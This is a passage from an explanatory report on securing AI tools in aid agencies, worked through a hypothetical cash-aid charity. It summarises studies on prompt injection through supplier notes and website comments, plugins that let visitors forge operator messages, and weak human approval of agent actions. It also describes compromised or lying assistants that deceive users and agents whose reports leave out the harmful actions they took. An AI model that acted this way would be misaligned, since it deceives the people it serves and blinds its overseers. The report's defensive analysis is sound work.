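To test attention directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, a research company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, though people who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but they were not working on their own code and had little to lose.

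Anthropic published these results to support a product change. It was making auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks commands in the user's place, the default. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have stopped

(937 + 6)/1,053 ≈ 89.6%

On these figures, a human reviewer adds almost nothing to the classifier. But the testers had to answer every request, and a reviewer who sees only the few that the classifier flags as doubtful might read them more carefully. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which includes changes to Tamarisk's payment list.

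Some users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files and found that weak human review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request included too little information, for example by showing a short command that would run a script but not what the script did.

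*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. A supplier therefore shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as a reason to give an agent more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work unsupervised more often but also interrupt it more when something looks unusual. Interrupting may stop a long task that is going wrong, but the assistant could delete forty households' records before anyone noticed.

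### Rules that still ask

Tamarisk could try to reduce the number of requests by having staff set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Although nobody was attacking the agent, seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

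People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the seven unrequested ones. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants in every group reported feeling in control.

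Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone approved. Even so, a rule that the assistant must ask before deleting households will probably protect them less than software that blocks it from deleting more than ten.

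### What the reviewer sees

Even an attentive reviewer has no reason to refuse a request that looks correct. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

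Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
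| The same facts, with the action's consequence linked to the steps behind it | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two screens ranges from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

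Office staff would probably do worse than the volunteers, because half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, while Tamarisk's staff might see one unsafe request a year. This difference in frequency could partly explain why 45% of unsafe requests failed with the plainest screen, while only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command.

At Tamarisk, an approval request to "update the payment list from partner 7's report" would hide the clerk's attack. A better request would show that the update removes forty households from a village partner 7 doesn't serve, and link to the report. Ordinary software has to write that description from its own records, because a manipulated assistant could misdescribe what it is about to do. Hossain and colleagues used a separate monitor for this. In a test without human reviewers, it detected 89.2% of 120 unsafe steps, but reviewers would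 get no help with the steps it missed.

The same principle applies to summaries. If Tamarisk's software linked each statement about last month's payments to the messages behind it, staff could see that most of the praise came from a few phones and could read the ten complaints of theft. The model should not choose which sources to show, because a malicious message can tell it to leave that message out, as the EchoLeak email told Copilot to do. Even with a correct link, staff could not tell that the clerk invented a death in his report.

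### Noticing a manipulated assistant

People rarely notice when an AI assistant they are using has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing between job applicants, with the help of an agent the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed any deception, and 2.7% correctly identified it. The researchers had not told participants to look for attacks, so the test was closer to ordinary work than a test in which half the requests are unsafe.

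Technical experts did worse in some of the tasks because they trusted how the agent worked and paid less attention to its output. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because the warnings made it seem open about its limits. Li and colleagues found that good warnings interrupt the user and make checking easy. At Tamarisk, a warning could stop an unusual deletion and open the family's registration record beside it. Such interruptions have to be rare, given what happens after 50 requests.

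A manipulated assistant can also be useful most of the time. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which teams of three students played a trivia game with an AI assistant. The assistant was fairly accurate for ten rounds, then began to choose when to lie. When it lied, it backed the team's most accurate player on a question that player had got wrong. The teams scored worse, even though they saw the correct answer after every round and trusted the assistant less as its mistakes accumulated. Tamarisk's staff would seldom get such feedback, because nobody tells them afterwards which summaries were false. The summary may also omit the harmful action, as the agents' replies did in most of the successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues recorded.

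In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents on web pages designed to trick visitors, for example into accepting unwanted advertising. Agents avoided more of the tricks when a person supervised them, but supervising narrowed people's attention and increased their mental effort.

### Checking answers in Sudan's war

Aid workers may have nobody to ask whether an AI's answer is right. Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, studied Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a network of volunteers who provide food, medical help and other aid during the war. Of the 89 volunteers who answered their survey, 49 (55.1%) used generative AI in this work. The team also interviewed nine users and six non-users.

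Their central finding is that AI was most useful where its output was hardest to verify. Volunteers turned to AI because fighting made doctors, engineers and colleagues difficult or dangerous to reach, but these were also the people who could have checked its answers. One volunteer was inspecting solar panels at a dialysis centre without a measuring tape and did not expect to be able to return. He used Google's Gemini to judge from photographs whether shadows would fall on the panels, and later discussed the result with the engineer who had installed them. Another volunteer imagined a girl having a seizure when taking her to a doctor would put her life at risk. In that case, nobody could check the AI's advice before acting on it.

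Some answers can't be checked against any document. Prices and exchange rates in Sudan can change within a week, and volunteers learn what a community needs by talking to people there. One volunteer may have the local knowledge, another a working phone, and a third responsibility for the final report, so checking an answer can require all three to reach each other.

In the survey, 70.8% of respondents agreed that AI output usually needs verification and 16.9% disagreed. The survey recorded opinions, and the researchers could not observe how carefully people checked. People can also be wrong when they suspect AI. One team wrote a proposal themselves and used AI only to organise it, but a donor questioned whether AI had written the whole project.

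The sample does not represent the network's more than 26,000 volunteers, because Ali and colleagues recruited through existing contacts and volunteers without a safe internet connection were less likely to take part. The study also looked at how people verify ordinary AI output, not at attacks. One can infer that a manipulator would benefit from the same conditions, for instance by planting a false report that a road is safe when no one can reach the people who live along it.

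### Confirming a change through a separate channel

Suppose a message asks Tamarisk to send a family's cash to a new account. Staff can't tell from the message alone whether the family wrote it. They could find out by calling the number the family gave at registration, or by asking the family in person at the next distribution. They must not call a number given in the message, because an attacker may have supplied it. Meta's chatbot made a similar mistake when it sent a confirmation code to the attacker's new email address.

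This check works because an attacker has to control two channels, so it fails if one person controls both. If the bribed clerk registered the family and wrote down his cousin's phone number as theirs, the cousin will confirm the change. Tamarisk would need contact details that its own staff had collected, at least for account changes and removals from the list.

Phone calls also exclude people who have lost their phone, share one or can't safely carry one. A volunteer who had worked on Sudan's front lines told Ali and colleagues that at the time "having a phone was itself a crime". If Tamarisk froze a family's cash to prevent theft until someone answered, the family could go without food. It could instead keep paying the old account until it confirmed the change, and let a family that had lost access to that account collect cash in person.

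### Sampling records for field visits

A reviewer in an office sees only records, and a field visit can show whether a household exists. Tamarisk can't visit all 10,000 households every month, but it can visit a random sample. If 2% of the records are false, the chance that 150 visits find at least one is

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

On average, though, the visits would find only 150 × 0.02 = 3 of the 200 false records. A random sample can therefore reveal that a problem exists, but it is a poor way to remove it. It also gives only a rough idea of the problem's size, since three false records in 150 are compatible with anything from about 40 to 570 on the whole list.

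Those three may still lead to others. If the same interviewer registered all of them, staff can visit more of the households he registered.

Fraud in one place is easier to miss. Suppose a clerk has invented forty households in a village with 400 on the list. They make up 0.4% of all records, so 150 visits spread across the district would find at least one only about 45% of the time. Thirty visits in that village would do so about 96% of the time:

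1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

The agency doesn't know in advance which village to choose. If the list covered 25 such villages, thirty visits in each would total 750, so a small agency might rotate between villages, starting with those where many records had recently changed.

Corrupt staff or partners can defeat the visits too. Software should draw the names at random after the list closes, and the partner should not learn them beforehand. Someone other than the person who registered the household should visit, and should ask about children and work before looking at the recorded answers. An empty house proves little, because the family may be at the market or have fled again.

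Visits to households on the list can't find the forty families the assistant deleted, so Tamarisk also needs to check a sample of removed households and rejected applications. If Tamarisk had removed 100 households that month, forty of them wrongly, visiting ten of the 100 at random would find at least one wrongful removal more than 99% of the time.

### Complaints, appeals and wrongful exclusion

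A household that receives money it shouldn't has a strong incentive not to report it. A family that wrongly loses its cash aid notices at once, but may be the only one who does. The agency's accounts show one fewer payment, just as they would if a fraud check had correctly stopped it.

To appeal, the family has to know that Tamarisk removed it and that the money isn't just late. It also has to know the reason, reach someone who can reverse the decision, and feel safe doing so. People who can't read, don't speak the agency's language or live far from its office are less likely to manage this, and they may also be among the poorest. An agency that counts successful appeals to measure its mistakes will therefore underestimate them.

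A complaint channel can't be independent if complaints about a village official pass through that official. At Tamarisk, complaints should go to someone who neither selects recipients nor handles cash, and people should be able to complain by phone or in person. AI can translate and sort the messages, but a person should read every report of missing money. Tamarisk should also visit villages that send no complaints, because people there may be satisfied, afraid or unaware that they can complain.

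Checks against fraud create some of the cases that people then have to appeal. Suppose software examines Tamarisk's list and flags 180 of the 200 false households, along with 3% of the 9,800 honest ones. If the agency suspends everyone it flags, then each month it

- saves 180 × $50 = $9,000 in false payments
- withholds 294 × $50 = $14,700 from honest families.

If a third of those honest families can't appeal, 98 of them lose their cash for good. Paying everyone until staff review their case would cost $9,000 a month, but no honest family would go hungry because of a software error. Tamarisk could still suspend payments immediately when the evidence was very strong, as it was for the 45,000 nearly identical interviews in Colombia.

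Suspension looks better with more accurate software. The amount saved equals the amount withheld when the false-alarm rate is 180/9,800, or about 1.8%. Many people would set the highest acceptable rate far lower, since a month without cash harms a poor family more than a false payment harms the agency. Tamarisk can't learn the rate from appeals, because some honest families never appeal. Its staff would have to visit a random sample of the flagged households.

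## Who should carry the work of defence: supplier, buyer or donor?

Visiting flagged households, reading logs and testing new models take staff time, and Tamarisk would have to pay for it from money that donors mostly give for families. Its supplier could make some of this work unnecessary by selling a safer product, and its donors could pay for the rest. But each of them has reasons to leave the work to someone else.

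The supplier controls the model, its filters and the timing of updates, but it doesn't know what depends on the payment list. Tamarisk decides what the assistant can read and change, but it can't retrain the model. The donor sets the grant conditions and runs none of the software. The families control nothing, and they would go without cash if the clerk's hidden passage worked.

Suppose an annual security test costs $6,000 and prevents an expected $20,000 a year in lost payments. The test is clearly worth doing. But if Tamarisk would bear only a tenth of the loss, in staff time spent putting things right, the test saves the agency

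0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000

The supplier might save nothing. Tamarisk may still pay for the test because it exists to help these families, but neither organisation has a financial reason to do so. Contracts, laws and grants can give them one.

### AI that nobody decided to buy

From 70 interviews and published material, Coppi concludes that AI mostly enters aid agencies through updates and add-ons to products they already use. The normal purchasing procedure covers only some of the ways AI comes in, so an agency may have systems it doesn't know about and therefore can't review.

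| How the tool arrives | Who decides | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase or licence | The agency's buyers | Purchasing procedure |
| Development in-house or with a partner | A project team | A mix of purchasing and project rules |
| App that an employee uses on a work device | The employee | At most, IT access controls |
| App that an employee uses on a personal device | The employee | None |
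| Update to a product already in use | The supplier | A notice of the update or of new terms |

The Irish Department of Justice bought Microsoft Copilot for public enquiries as part of a larger contract for a cloud-based customer service system. It ran no separate purchasing process for the chatbot, and the chatbot's cost was not visible in the overall price. The department said it had tested Copilot on questions from its customer service team. When outside experts repeated the test, most of the answers were wrong or misleading. When a rights group investigated, the department could not provide a data protection impact assessment.

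Even when an agency runs a purchasing process, it tends to choose by price, as if the product would stay the same after the sale. Buyers often lack technical training, and even the smallest organisations may go through dozens of audits a year. Many check whether a product uses AI by searching its description for keywords. None of the organisations Coppi consulted had an official procedure for buying AI systems.

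Employees also choose by price, and many use free or cheap personal accounts. Coppi says these offer weaker privacy and security than the expensive versions, and most of the agencies he assessed seemed unsure how to regulate their use. If a Tamarisk employee pasted a partner's report into a free chatbot, the agency would have no log of what the chatbot read.

Interviews can reveal how AI gets into agencies, but they can't establish how often each route occurs.

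### How an upgrade changed Tessa

The US National Eating Disorders Association and its supplier, Cass, still disagree about the upgrade that turned Tessa from a chatbot with prepared answers into a generative one. Cass says its contract allowed the upgrade. The association's leaders say Cass never told them about it and that they would not have approved it. According to Coppi, it is still unclear who was responsible.

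Nobody attacked Tessa, but the upgrade also gave potential attackers more to exploit, because a generative chatbot can produce sentences that no employee has seen. If Tamarisk limited its chatbot to fifty answers written by staff, a similar upgrade could remove that protection overnight, perhaps without changing how the web page looks.

### Chatbot plugins on small websites

Many small organisations add a chatbot to their website with a plugin, a ready-made component that connects the site to a commercial language model. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 such plugins and found them on 10,417 websites in an archive from August 2024. By April 2025 the number had grown to 17,474. Charities, universities and local governments were among the users.

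Eight plugins, on about 8,000 of the sites, had the visitor's browser resend the conversation with every new question and never checked whether the visitor had altered it. This let an attacker invent earlier messages. With seven of the plugins, the attacker could also forge messages from the site's operator, whose instructions the model is trained to obey first. Forged conversations made attempts to misuse the chatbots three to eight times as successful.

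Fifteen plugins could copy text from the website to help the chatbot answer questions, but they didn't separate the owner's text from strangers' comments. Seven of them passed the copied text to the model with the operator's authority. In tests on 11 commercial models, labelling such text as tool output was the safest method, and other methods made attacks up to five times as successful. All these models are now old, and current ones may resist attacks better, but a plugin that mislabels a stranger's comment still undermines the model's training.

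To see whether real sites were exposed, the researchers picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Only 36 visibly displayed customer reviews or comments on their product pages, so the researchers asked those shops' chatbots about customers' complaints. Thirteen chatbots repeated details from the reviews, which shows that a reviewer's words could reach the model, not that anyone had attacked the shops.

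Small organisations are exposed partly because plugins are cheap and promise to spare them the technical work. Kaya and colleagues left out the more expensive services used by larger companies, considering them generally less prone to these flaws. Many site owners also seem to check their chatbots rarely. Of 200 sites checked, only 125 had a working chatbot, and a common fault was that the owner's account with the model supplier had reached its usage limit. An owner who hasn't noticed that the chatbot is broken is unlikely to notice that someone has manipulated it. Even a careful owner would have trouble detecting manipulation, because most of the plugins that copied website text didn't show in their logs which text the model had received.

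The repairs are a strong argument for giving suppliers more of the work. After the researchers reported the flaws, the company behind the most popular plugin stopped visitors from forging conversations. About 4,000 of the 8,000 affected sites used that plugin, so one company's repair fixed the flaw on about half of them. The second most popular plugin remained vulnerable but began to log a warning when it detected a forgery. Many other plugins did not change.

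Kaya and colleagues also built two cheap defences that suppliers could add:

- A program that finds strangers' comments on a page, so that the owner can keep them from the chatbot, cost about five cents a page. On three pages from each of ten shops, it found the right sections and made one false identification.
- Stricter instructions for the chatbot's tools, written by a language model, cut attack success by 40% to 75%.

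A supplier could develop these once for thousands of customers. Few charities could develop them at all.

### Reviewing suppliers after the purchase

Coppi wants agencies to assume that uncertainty about a product will last for the whole contract. Any change involving AI could raise new doubts about whether the product is still suitable. He would combine purchasing, IT, legal, policy and cybersecurity staff in one permanent team that watches suppliers and looks for unusual behaviour in the agency's systems.

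He borrows the idea of zero trust from cybersecurity, where it means that software checks each request for access, even from inside the network. For suppliers, it means that a long and friendly relationship is no evidence that the next update is safe. At Tamarisk, the supplier's technicians would get access only for a particular repair, and the agency would keep the limit on removing households in its own payment software, where an update to the assistant could not change it.

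The review also has to cover the supplier's own suppliers. Coppi gives the example of an agency in Myanmar whose biometric system might depend on American cloud storage, Chinese scanners and a software licence on a server in a third country. Any of them could change after the contract begins.

An agency may also receive AI-written code from a contractor without buying any AI itself. Coppi cites tests in which the security company CrowdStrike had DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, write code. When the testers mentioned that the software was for an industrial system in Tibet, the chance of severe security flaws rose by almost half, to 27.2%. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. Aid agencies often work in places whose names are politically sensitive, so they have particular reason to test such code before using it.

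Some of Coppi's interviewees doubted that more assessments would help. Purchasing teams are already overstretched, and an agency that depends on a large technology company may be unable to get the information it asks for or to act on it. If Tamarisk's supplier issued weekly updates and each took a day to review, the reviews would fill about a fifth of one employee's working year. Tamarisk could instead run an automatic test after every update and do a full review only when the model, its permissions or its sources change. But Coppi notes that a client who refuses an update may still lose the service.

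A few interviewees said that an agency unable to secure its systems should give up digital tools. Coppi replies that this would send most aid organisations back to paper, because AI is spreading into ordinary software. But Tamarisk can keep using email and still stop its assistant from editing the payment list. Coppi doesn't report a trial of continuous review, so its cost and effect on the number of incidents are unknown.

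### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts the main security duty on the supplier, which it calls the provider. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality, but not prompt injection, though the general duty appears to cover it. Security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, and the article sets no maximum attack success rate.

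The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to assess eligibility for essential public benefits or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A charity that distributes its own aid seems to fall outside that category. Tamarisk could fall within it if, for example, an EU government hired it to pay benefits to refugees in that country. Probably only some of its four systems would then be high-risk.

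| System | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility score | Yes, if software learned the points from data | The Act doesn't count rules written entirely by people as AI |
| Assistant that edits the payment list | Yes | It can withdraw a family's benefit |
| Fingerprint check at the pay point | No | The Act exempts checks that only confirm a claimed identity |
| Public chatbot | No | It gives general information and decides nobody's claim |

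The buyer of a high-risk system has duties too, such as following the supplier's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping its logs. A buyer can legally become the provider by using a general-purpose product for a high-risk purpose. Tamarisk might take on the Article 15 duties if it connected an ordinary office assistant to the payment list, even though it could not inspect or retrain the model.

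These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, buyers have to rely mainly on their contracts and on older laws, including the EU's data protection rules, which require appropriate security for personal data.

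Courts can also act without an AI law. Coppi recalls that in 2020 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop using SyRI, a system that combined personal data from several databases to look for fraud. The court found that SyRI violated the right to respect for private life.

### UN agencies and the Red Cross

A family that loses aid from a UN agency usually can't take it to a national court. Under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, the UN and its programmes, including WFP, are immune from every form of legal process unless the UN waives that immunity. The Convention requires the UN to provide a way to settle private disputes, such as those over contracts, but a recipient has no contract with WFP's software supplier and may have no practical way to bring a claim.

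The ICRC is a private association under Swiss law with an international mandate. Agreements with many of the states where it works give it similar immunities, and it has its own data protection rules and a body to oversee them. Most other aid organisations, such as Tamarisk, are subject to ordinary national law.

If UN agencies had no immunity, a government at war could use its own courts to demand the names and locations of people receiving aid. But immunity also leaves recipients dependent on an agency's internal rules, so an agency that wants them to trust its systems needs a complaints body that can order a correction. The agency's suppliers don't share its immunity, and it can write security duties into their contracts whether or not the AI Act applies.

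### What small agencies could share

Agencies can share computers and testing. The UN's computing centre offers UN agencies hosting and a closed-off environment for trying out AI. Signpost AI publishes most of its code for others to reuse. Coppi reports that in some early donor-backed projects, small organisations found that building a tool cost almost as much as buying one. He warns that the comparison leaves out organisations that couldn't afford the staff to try.

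Sharing reduces the number of places to defend but makes each failure larger. Suppose 20 agencies each have a 5% chance of a break-in every year, so that on average one of them suffers a break-in annually. If they moved to a better-defended shared host with a 1% chance, the average would fall to

20 × 0.01 = 0.2 agencies a year

But a single break-in would expose all 20. The agencies would also need to agree in advance who informs recipients and who pays for the damage. Shared services can also close. DEEP, a crisis information analysis platform dating from the 2015 Nepal earthquake, shut down in 2025 for lack of money.

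Aid agencies can share a security specialist more easily than each can hire one. If a specialist cost $80,000 a year and ten agencies split the cost, each would pay $8,000. The arrangement would work well for reviewing permissions and testing updates, but a flaw in a product they all use could hit all ten agencies on the same day, and they would then need outside help. The CiviCERT network already helps civil society groups respond to digital attacks, and Coppi wants donors to help aid agencies join such networks.

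Better contract terms cost little to write. Tamarisk would want its supplier to

- give notice before changing the model or adding AI, and leave new features off until the agency turns them on
- keep the old version available while the agency tests the new one
- report security incidents within a fixed number of hours
- name the other companies that handle the agency's data.

Madigan, in *Responsible AI in Humanitarian Delivery*, adds that the contract should set how long a supplier keeps data. Coppi also recommends financial penalties. A large supplier has little reason to negotiate these terms with one small agency, so agencies would do better to bargain together. NetHope, a consortium of more than 60 aid organisations, has a code of conduct that commits members to a common approach to assessing and buying AI. Notice of a change still helps only if someone tests the change, so contract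 terms work best when agencies also share staff who can do the testing.

Donors could pay for both the specialist and the annual test. Tamarisk gives out $6 million a year, and its $14,000 share of the two would be about 0.2% of that. If the money came out of the cash programme, 23 households would lose their place for a year. A separate security grant would avoid that, but Madigan reports that donors have funded only 20% of humanitarian appeals, so the grant may also take money from aid elsewhere.

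Donors can get more for their money by funding work that many agencies use. The UK government is paying for SAFE AI, a framework for checking AI in humanitarian work. The CDAC Network is developing it with the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory. Madigan describes the framework as forthcoming and gives no costs or results. Testing a widely used assistant and sharing the findings with every agency would be especially useful to agencies that can't afford their own tests.

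Donors also create some of the risks. Coppi found that local organisations sometimes use biometrics because a donor requires them. A donor that insists on a fingerprint database should pay to protect it for as long as it exists, including after the grant ends.
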